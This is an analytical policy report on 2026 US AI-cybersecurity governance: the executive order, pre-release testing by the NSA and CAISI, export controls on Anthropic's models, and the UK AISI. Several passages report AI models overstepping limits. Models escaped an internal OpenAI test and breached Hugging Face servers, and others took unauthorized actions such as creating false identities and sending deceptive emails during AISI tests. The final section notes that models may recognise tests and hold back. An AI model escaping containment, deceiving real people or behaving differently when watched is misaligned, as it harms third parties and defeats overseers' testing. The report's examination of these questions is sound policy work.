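The reported complaints were about Cairncross's pace and the division of work. They don't support Frazier's conclusion that Cairncross opposed a more aggressive response. Later in May, he and Bessent were both among a group of officials trying to rescue the order, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. A White House official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation* called Cairncross "caught in the middle" between people who wanted a lighter approach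 and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who thought the order did not go far enough. Cairncross and Bessent probably both wanted an order but disagreed over how fast to produce it and who would carry it out.

Each could say he was doing his job, and only the president, or a chief of staff acting for him, could settle the matter.

### What House members asked for

Thirty-five House members from both parties, led by Ohio Republican Bob Latta, sent Cairncross a letter on May 13. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) counted 32 signatories, but the copy published by the Office of Rep. Bob Latta (2026) lists 35. Axios also reported that the order was late because officials disagreed about how far to regulate and because Trump was about to leave for China.

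The members wanted ONCD to bring agencies and companies together, with CISA leading the work on software flaws and the Commerce Department supporting it with tests and technical standards. Their seven requests included a plan for the flood of flaws that AI would find, early access to models for vetted defenders, a way to notice sudden jumps in what models can do, and a list of legal barriers that Congress might need to remove. They asked for a briefing within 30 days and a written plan within 45.

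They also wanted "clear, consistent criteria" for deciding who may use a powerful model. The White House had reportedly opposed Anthropic's proposal to give more organizations access to Mythos Preview, and the members thought such decisions needed a standard. The order Trump signed three weeks later included a version of their early-access idea, but it departed from their proposed division of labor by putting Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws.

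### The signing that Trump called off

In the third week of May, the drafters thought they had an agreement. Cairncross and two other officials briefed David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks told them he could accept the order, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*. On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of the big AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon.

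That night Sacks began raising objections, and on Thursday morning he phoned the president. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Wiles had not known about the call either. She and Bessent were unhappy about it, according to *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

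Accounts differ on who else influenced Trump. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* cites a Washington Post report that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also called him. Musk denied this and said he and the president spoke only after the decision, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. These explanations are largely compatible, since a call from Sacks would have had more effect on a president who already disliked the idea.

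Sacks told the president that the order was hardly necessary because AI companies were already cooperating with the government before they released models, and that it might slow American companies when they were only narrowly ahead of China. He also feared that a voluntary review would work like a licensing system, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

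Most of the draft was hard to describe as regulation. It directed agencies to secure their own systems and hire more cyber specialists, and it stated that it did not authorize compulsory licensing. The review period came closer to regulation. It let the government study a model for up to 90 days before release, and Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a company that took part would release its models later than one that did not. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who noted that six models came out in a recent three-month period. Technology companies had reportedly asked for 14 days, and several AI executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share a model 90 days before release.

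Sacks's fear that a future administration could turn the voluntary program into a licensing system is less convincing. A later president could certainly delete the clause against licensing, but a president who wanted licensing could also try to create it without an existing program. Canceling the program does little more than remove a convenient starting point.

Frazier and Rozenshtein objected most to how the decision was made. Officials had negotiated the text with each other and consulted companies, and then one person outside that process undid it. They warned that without settled rules the government would get access to models case by case through private channels, and improvise under pressure when something went wrong.

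### From 90 days to 30

Some officials insisted that Trump had only postponed the order, and Wiles took charge of the group trying to revive it. Some of Trump's supporters also disagreed with Sacks. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others from Trump's political movement had urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

On June 2 Trump signed a new version of the executive order, which Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) called a surprise. CSIS found it largely similar to the leaked draft, except that the early-access period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Sacks dropped his opposition after that change, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The new version could be made compulsory later at least as easily as the old one, so Sacks probably cared more about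 the delay than about the risk of a compulsory scheme.

The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* described the draft's 90 days as the time before a model's public release. The signed order's 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", the selected organizations that get it before everyone else. If those partners get a model some weeks before the public does, the government has more than 30 days before general release. But it has to do its first assessment much faster than under the draft, and a company may offer fewer than 30 days.

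### Which office got which task

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) led the drafting of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, but the signed text does not put the director in charge of any of its tasks.

| Task | Who leads | The national cyber director's part |
|---|---|---|
| Protect military and national security systems | Defense Department and the Committee on National Security Systems | None |
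| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies' systems | Homeland Security, through CISA | Advises |
| Set up the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Advises |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Coordinates, along with CISA |
| Expand cybersecurity hiring | Office of Personnel Management | None |
| Design classified tests and voluntary early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Advises on behalf of the chief of staff |
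| Decide which models count as covered frontier models | NSA director | Advises |

CSIS criticized the choice of Treasury for the clearinghouse, because much of the government's cyber expertise is in ONCD and the Defense and Homeland Security departments. Frazier and Rozenshtein could not see the reason for the choice and suggested that it reflected Bessent's influence. One argument for it is that the clearinghouse depends on companies volunteering information, and a source told Axios that the private sector and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent as a "sober actor". Another is that CISA had far fewer people than it used to.

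CSIS also worried that the order gave Wiles, a political strategist, a role in choosing the covered models. But the order leaves that choice to the head of the NSA, though it requires the agencies that design the tests to consult the chief of staff through the national cyber director.

Cairncross may have had more influence in practice than the order's text gave him. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times credits him with implementing the order. But to do so, he had to persuade departments that had their own instructions from the president.

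The order also leaves open who decides if the government and a developer disagree. The Brennan Center points out that it does not cover what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished or the two sides have agreed on a fix. Since the program is voluntary, the company can apparently release the model anyway, though companies soon had reason to doubt that it would be so simple.

### The export controls of June 12

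On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The bureau was using its power to control exports of sensitive technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. Anthropic took both models down, and according to Lawfare they returned on July 1.

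The Brennan Center reports that the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned that foreign adversaries might exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. That company was probably Amazon, which, according to Axios, had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent. So Treasury received the warning and Commerce acted on it, both outside the process that the president had approved ten days earlier. That process did not exist yet, as the order had given agencies until August 1 to design it, with Commerce only as an adviser.

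Commerce did not break the order, though. The clause against licensing provides only that the section on frontier models does not authorize a licensing requirement. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and control over exports is one of them. A company that took the first clause as a promise that the government would never block a release read too much into it.

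Axios judged that Lutnick had in effect created a licensing regime that could extend to other AI companies. Sacks had feared this outcome, but it came from an existing law rather than the voluntary review. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted improvised intervention if there was no settled process, and their prediction looks closer to what happened, although they wrote before Trump signed the order. Signing it was evidently not enough to prevent improvisation, at least until the agencies had set up a process.

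The administration had a reasonable argument for moving quickly. If foreign adversaries really could get around the restrictions on a powerful hacking model, waiting until August for a testing process made little sense. One senior official told Axios that Lutnick was "fixing a problem". But according to the Brennan Center, some people wondered whether the Defense Department's feud with Anthropic had influenced Commerce, which the administration's allies denied. The department had been fighting Anthropic since February, when it labeled the company a supply chain risk over limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models. A federal judge had found that decision unconstitutional.

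The clash between Bessent and Cairncross got worse afterward, though the White House said the two were working closely together. Cairncross and Chris Fall, who heads CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, were both holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was at the G7 summit leading talks about expanding access to advanced models.

### What the law lets the director do

By law, the national cyber director can mostly only make recommendations. The director can review a department's cybersecurity budget and object to it, but cannot change it. The director also cannot order an agency to fix its systems, which CISA can do for civilian agencies through binding directives. The director cannot stop a department from using its own legal authority, as Commerce did in June, or make a company hand over a model.

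Costello and Montgomery, quoted by Frazier, criticized the law for giving the director "functions and responsibilities but few authorities" beyond those the president already had. They therefore thought the director's influence would depend on being close to the president.

The events of May 2026 fit this argument well. Sacks no longer held the White House job that had made him responsible for AI, yet he stopped the order with a telephone call. Bessent ran a large department with legal powers but did not know what was happening. On that day, access to the president counted for more than formal authority. In June, by contrast, Commerce could act against Anthropic only through a power that Congress had given it. Access to the president may be enough for a director to delay an order, but restricting a model requires a department with the legal power to do it.

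### Frazier's proposals

Frazier wants Congress to strengthen the office, as it did with the US trade representative. The State Department led trade negotiations through the 1950s. Congress worried that foreign policy was shaping trade decisions, so in 1962 it created a special representative in the Executive Office of the President, and later gave the post more money and legal authority. President Carter's administration expanded it again. By the end of the 1970s, the law made the representative the country's chief trade negotiator, with "primary responsibility" for trade policy.

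Frazier proposes three similar changes for the cyber director:

- Congress would give the director primary responsibility, within the Executive Office of the President, for national cyber strategy, and lead responsibility for the response to new cyber risks.
- The office would get the power to make sure that agencies' regulations do not conflict with each other or with national cyber policy.
- The director would get more authority over what agencies spend on cybersecurity. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which first proposed the post, has warned that without it federal resources are missing, scattered or duplicated.

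The first change would have strengthened Cairncross's case for leading instead of Bessent. It would not have helped him against Sacks, because Congress can put an official in charge of a policy but cannot make the president ignore someone else's call. Frazier concedes that his reforms would not guarantee better policy.

The comparison with trade also has limits. Other governments have to deal with the trade representative because the representative negotiates for the United States, but the cyber director has no equivalent task. The people who defend networks, test models and break into foreign systems work for CISA, CAISI and the NSA, and a director with more responsibility would still depend on them.

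A more powerful director could also have done harm in this case. If Cairncross had been able to overrule the agencies, the first draft might have reached the president with its privacy and legal problems unresolved. More power makes a good director more effective, but it also makes a director's mistakes more harmful, and Congress cannot know who will hold the post in five years.

The spending proposal seems the safest of the three. Budgets follow an annual timetable, and OMB and Congress would still review the result, so a bad decision by the director would be fairly easy to catch. The second proposal might have mattered most in June, but only if Congress had written it to cover individual orders such as the Commerce letter as well as general regulations.

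### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. He had just hosted the heads of the leading AI companies, who signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that its creation followed several alarming incidents, including attempts by AI agents to hack into federal databases.

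Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. According to a charter described in the press, he has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management. Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth among the members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

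None of the four leaders made a career in AI research or in securing networks. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton spent more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped set up and lead the cybersecurity practice, and later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor in New York. Ferguson is also a lawyer. Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They know regulation, business and hiring well, but they need other people for technical judgments, as Cairncross did.

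The group must report to the president within 120 days, by around February 1, 2027. The report is to cover standards for advanced models, the damage that excessive regulation could do, and the risks of AI, including those to cybersecurity and civil liberties. The group will also review how agencies learn of breaches at AI companies and of attempts to get around models' safeguards. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says the group will recommend better ways to respond, including under powers the government already has. According to its reported charter, the group will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report such incidents. Such a requirement could matter a great deal, because in June the government apparently learned of a problem with Anthropic's models from another company.

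CISA was missing from the task force announcement, as *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted the next day. A month later, the agency was still absent from public discussion of the group. Trump explicitly asked the task force to work with infrastructure operators, and CISA has spent years building relationships with them. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warning that the group could stumble in this work because of CISA's absence.

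It is unclear whether CISA is entirely absent from the group's work. Under its reported charter, the group is to coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. But in MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*, a White House official named offices that had worked closely with Clayton, and CISA was not among them. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* had already reported in May 2026 that CISA was playing a secondary role in the response to Mythos Preview, although its acting director had joined some of the early calls.

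Members of Congress have tried to involve CISA. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that on November 17 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked Clayton to gather AI developers, infrastructure operators and several federal agencies, including CISA, for a national effort on cyber defense. In their letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), the senators asked for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for defensive AI tools and for CISA to help spread those tools to banks, hospitals, utilities and others. House members had proposed a similar division of labor to Cairncross in May.

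Two of those House members, the Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, criticized the task force itself. Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's criticism is harder to answer, because a group that the president created by announcement can disappear just as easily. Gottheimer's question can't be answered until the report is out.

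Clayton's defense is that the United States must stay ahead in AI to manage its dangers, including those from foreign adversaries. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. He expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and points to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. That comparison supports a light approach less than it may seem to, because both bodies have legal powers to inspect and punish companies, while the task force has none of its own.

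The group also has a practical argument in its favor. In May, nobody below the president could settle the dispute between Treasury and ONCD, and a chair with a clear mandate might be able to settle such disputes. Sacks also now has a recognized place in the discussion, so he can object while officials are still writing a policy. He could have done so in May as well, so he may not use the opportunity.

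### Intelligence, AI and cyber policy under one official

Since November 23, Clayton has also been acting national cyber director. Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director* notes that he oversees 18 intelligence agencies as well. No previous national cyber director had nearly as much authority.

The combination has advantages. Clayton sees intelligence about what foreign governments and criminals are doing with AI, and can use it directly when he advises on defense. He can also ask the NSA for technical help, which Cairncross had to persuade the agency to provide. Most importantly, fewer people have to agree before the government acts. Because one official holds both posts, a dispute between the AI lead and the cyber lead cannot delay a decision for weeks.

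But some of those disputes are useful. Intelligence agencies sometimes want to keep a software flaw secret so they can use it to spy, whereas a cyber director's job is generally to get flaws fixed. The government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the House letter asked whether that process needed changes to handle the number of flaws AI would find. If the head of intelligence is also the president's main cyber adviser, the president may hear only one recommendation when there should be two. Clayton might weigh the interests fairly, but outsiders would find it difficult to tell.

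Secrecy adds to that difficulty. Görgen argued in May that moving model testing to intelligence agencies would hide the results from the public, since those agencies classify their work by default and answer mainly to congressional intelligence committees. The same concern applies to policy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, noted that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, unusual subjects for an intelligence chief. Hospitals and water companies may hesitate to report their weaknesses to an official who also runs spy agencies, and foreign customers of American AI companies may hesitate even more.

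An official with three demanding jobs has to delegate most of the work in each, and industry representatives complained when Cairncross, who had only one, did the same. Davies can take on much of the cyber work as senior adviser, but she lacks a confirmed director's authority. Her confirmation would again give the president a separate cyber adviser, while leaving Clayton in charge of both intelligence and AI policy. Neither the June order nor the task force's charter, as reported, establishes how disagreements between Clayton and the new director would be resolved.

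## How the government learns what a new model can do

To advise the president well on AI hacking, Clayton and Davies need to know what the newest models can do, preferably before the models go on sale. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets out a process for this. A developer approaches the government about a model, specialists run classified tests on it, and the NSA director decides whether it is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber ability passes a secret threshold. The government can then examine the model for up to 30 days, and the government and the developer choose "trusted partners" who may use it before everyone else. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until August 1, 2026, to design this process.

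### The first approach and the classified tests

Under the order the White House published, the process starts when a developer asks about a model. The developer can ask while the model is still under development, but it has to guess when to do so because the threshold is secret. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves them free to share very little.

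On August 4, White House staff went over the finished rules, known as the framework, with a few companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. A closed-source model is one whose developer does not let people download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The framework does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks.

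The framework therefore leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). This makes little practical difference for Chinese models, whose developers were never likely to volunteer them to the NSA, but it matters more for American companies that release weights. Testing before release is more valuable for an open model because nobody can recall it, whereas a developer can withdraw or repair a closed one. The administration also has a competing aim, since Cairncross said in August that the White House wanted American open-source models to become the world's preferred choice (CyberScoop, 2026, *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*). But some in the industry fear that the exclusion will hurt open models, because customers may prefer closed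 ones that look government-approved.

The tests require rare skills. Testers have to write exploits, build realistic practice networks and set up the model to perform at its best, and everyone involved needs a security clearance. The Treasury is unlikely to employ many such people. The order gives the task to all three agencies, but the NSA presumably does most of the technical work.

The test questions are worth keeping secret because developers could train models on leaked questions, and a high score would then mean little. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that the threshold could be public even if the tests are not. Export rules have long published limits such as encryption key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The comparison is imperfect because a key's length is a single number that its maker knows, while hacking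 ability has no agreed unit. De Mooy also suggests using computing power as a first screen, which developers could at least measure themselves.

The order does not require developers to come forward. If a developer does not, the government can still test the model, but only once the public also has access, and only in the public version, with its safeguards on.

### Who decides that a model is covered

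The NSA director designates covered models after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. The order is less clear about who sets the threshold for designation. One sentence tells the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to determine it, and the next gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, takes this to mean that the three agencies set the threshold and the director applies it to each model. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), thinks the director does both. She objects that nobody outside would then have the expertise to catch a mistake.

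Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors and leaving the final decision to the agencies. The centers take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would probably be better at finding technical errors than at challenging the NSA's judgment. They would also need time, and a 30-day review leaves little of it.

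The threshold can be fixed or move with the technology. "State-of-the-art" suggests that it moves. This keeps the number of covered models small, but a model that alarmed the government in April 2026 could drop out a year later while remaining just as dangerous. A fixed threshold would avoid this but would cover more models every month, including cheap ones, until the NSA had too many to examine. Officials seem to have preferred a moving one. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper ones.

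Designation under the order identifies a model that the government would like to examine, but does not oblige the developer to do anything. The order provides no way to appeal a designation, and states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

### The 30 days of access

During the review, officials from several agencies examine the model. They need the same skills as the people who run the classified tests. They also need to guard the model, because a thief who copied its weights could remove its safeguards. The reported rules require high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model.

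They would also limit employees' access to it during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the company's own staff. That would be a significant change, because developers use unreleased models for their own work. But the order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access, so the rule might apply to government employees. It is unclear from accounts of the August meeting which reading is right.

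Officials told companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible. A nearly finished model shows what the public will get, including its safeguards. Testing an earlier version would give the government more time to prepare, but the results might no longer apply at launch.

Testing nearly finished models also does not prevent harm during a company's earlier internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit over the government's secrecy, recounts that OpenAI and two independent groups had published detailed accounts by the end of August. The groups found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and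 some 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy adds that outside researchers cannot tell whether the government tests for such behavior.

A company can refuse to hand over its model, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have made a permit compulsory without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Refusal can still have consequences. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the government is a significant customer for many developers. In June, Commerce also used export controls against Anthropic. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. To get them lifted, Anthropic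 agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

### Choosing the trusted partners

The partners are meant to use their early access to make critical infrastructure safer. Whoever chooses them needs to know which companies' software the rest of the economy depends on, and whether those companies can keep a hacking tool secure. The government has not published any criteria for the choice. Liu wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI, to write criteria based on what an organization does.

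Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced the best evidence of how partners are chosen for early access. On October 30 ONCD refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to describe them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary on a small news site, 28 of the records are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD.

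It appears that developers propose their own customers and the government approves them. ONCD is more involved than its advisory role in the order suggests. This method is fast, and developers know which of their customers can handle a powerful model. But an organization that is not already a customer has no obvious way to get access. Protect Democracy raises this problem for independent and open-source developers. It probably also affects the rural hospitals and local utilities that another section of the order promises to help.

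If a developer rejects the government's choice of partners, nothing in the order stops it from choosing its own.

### How the government has used early access so far

Some of the process was running before the framework existed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 25 | Earliest withheld message clearing partners for early access |
| June 26 | OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
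| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| July 31 | Date on the seven-page framework |
| August 4 | White House staff go over the framework with selected companies |
| September 17 | Latest withheld message clearing partners |

The government was clearing partners for a covered model more than five weeks before the deadline for the tests that determine which models are covered. The tests may have been ready early, officials may have proceeded without them, or the people who wrote the October list may have applied the label afterward.

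The messages show that officials used the partner process for nearly three months, but not how many models the NSA has tested, what it found or whether it ever asked a company to change something. They are also weak evidence that the 30-day review is working, because the government could approve a list of customers without examining the model.

The administration plans to keep the framework private. On August 3 an unnamed White House official told Axios that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that on August 4 officials told companies the administration would hold a public event about the framework later that month. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right later wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, according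 to Semafor.

In September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the lawsuit but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some of its legal grounds for withholding the framework look weak. One is the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified records. The official's remark in August suggests the framework was not classified at the time, so this exemption may not apply unless someone classified it afterward. Another exemption covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. Deliberation normally means advice given before a decision, so it fits a draft better than finished rules that officials have discussed with outside companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

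The government cited a draft executive order, which it is also withholding, as the legal basis for the whole program. The draft is dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing.

Reed Albergotti partly defends the secrecy in his Semafor column. He thinks the private sector knows more about AI safety than the government does, and that the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on attack and defense, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair reason to hide what the tests find, but a weaker one to hide how a company enters the process. Semafor heard industry concerns that firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about the process.

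### What "licensing in practice" means

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner, who works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had already made the argument in August in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He means that the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although no law requires a license. He accepts that no single step created such a system and bases his case on the sequence of events. Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then waited for approval.

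Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. Conner infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since a delay of about two weeks would hurt it far less than a dispute with the government.

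People on the right reached the same conclusion. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the program as a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has said the program could become more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under President Biden.

Cairncross defended the arrangement by saying that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of completion. He wanted a network of contacts between government and industry that could adapt to each new incident. Models do change very quickly, so this is a good argument against writing specific tests into law. But the government could still tell companies who decides, how long a decision takes and how to contest it, because none of these has to change with every new model.

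"Licensing" describes June and July well. Whether it still applies is less clear, because the public does not know if any developer has delayed a general release under the finished framework. The clearest test would come if a developer refused the review and released a covered model anyway. If the government did nothing, the program would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper. A real license would at least come with published conditions and a way to challenge a refusal. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts.

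### CAISI's tests and its limited resources

The Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, was examining models long before the order. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow it to test in classified settings.

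Testing a model with reduced safeguards is important because testers learn little about its hacking ability when it refuses to hack. An attacker might find a way around the refusal, as Amazon's researchers reportedly did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

The order did not obviously build on this experience, since Commerce only advises on the new tests. CAISI might deal with the companies and test for many kinds of danger, while the NSA handles hacking and makes the formal decision. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* relayed reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. But the government has not explained whether the NSA uses CAISI's results or repeats its tests. If the NSA repeats them, a developer has to support two sets of government testers in the weeks before a launch.

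CAISI's budget is tiny for a unit that has to keep up with companies spending billions. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, while the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. The two figures may cover different things. In July, according to FedScoop, Republican House member Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment.

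CAISI also lacks stable leadership. The administration removed its first choice of director within days in April. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman now has two jobs, and CAISI has had no permanent head while the government puts the framework into practice. The unit also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

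In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross about the reported halt in a letter released on June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing in November, three months after the agencies' deadline for carrying out the order.

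The government has published little, but NIST does list a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. CAISI can download such a model without signing a confidentiality agreement, and publishing the results would not offend an American company. These two facts may explain why the assessment was published, but the public still learns least about the American models that the order is mainly about.

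Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials there could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. CAISI is not currently publishing its results, so outsiders cannot tell if someone changes them.

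### The comparison with the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times CAISI's budget by the Associated Press's figure, which would put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. With IFP's higher figure for CAISI, the ratio is closer to five. Most of this money probably has to go to staff, since even AISI's hardest test was cheap to run but took months to build.

If one technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overhead, a $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and an $80 million budget for 320, assuming neither institute spent anything on computing power. These are rough estimates, not actual staff numbers, but the real gap is unlikely to be small. The NSA's experts narrow the gap in hacking skill, though the size of their contribution is secret.

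The two institutes seem to have similar access to American models, and both have received versions with weakened safeguards. AISI's results of December 1 covered OpenAI's newest models, so the framework has not shut Britain out of testing altogether. The results do not show whether AISI can get models before release, which was uncertain in August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

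The largest visible difference is in publishing. AISI published its method, the number of successful runs and how the test was unrealistic, so security teams in any country can judge what the result means for them. An American hospital that wants a government assessment of how well OpenAI's models can hack has to rely on the British one.

AISI's experience also shows that a larger budget does not make the work safe. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during AISI's cybersecurity tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet with important safeguards off. It regards the 19 actions as a few connected behaviors and does not fully understand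 why the models turned to real targets. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

### Why cyber ability is hard to measure

A government with enough staff and access would still struggle to measure how well a model can hack.

Once every new model completes a test, a full score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one, as AISI found with its older ranges. This is a particular problem for the NSA, which needs the test to support a threshold. If every leading model reaches the threshold score, the designation no longer distinguishes between them. The agency can keep adding harder tasks, but then it can't easily compare this year's results with last year's.

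A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Practice networks tend to be small and tidy, with few of the traces that real employees leave, and a model trained on a lot of text about cybersecurity could notice this. It might then hold back, or take risks it would avoid elsewhere. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but the model may not write down everything that affects its behavior.

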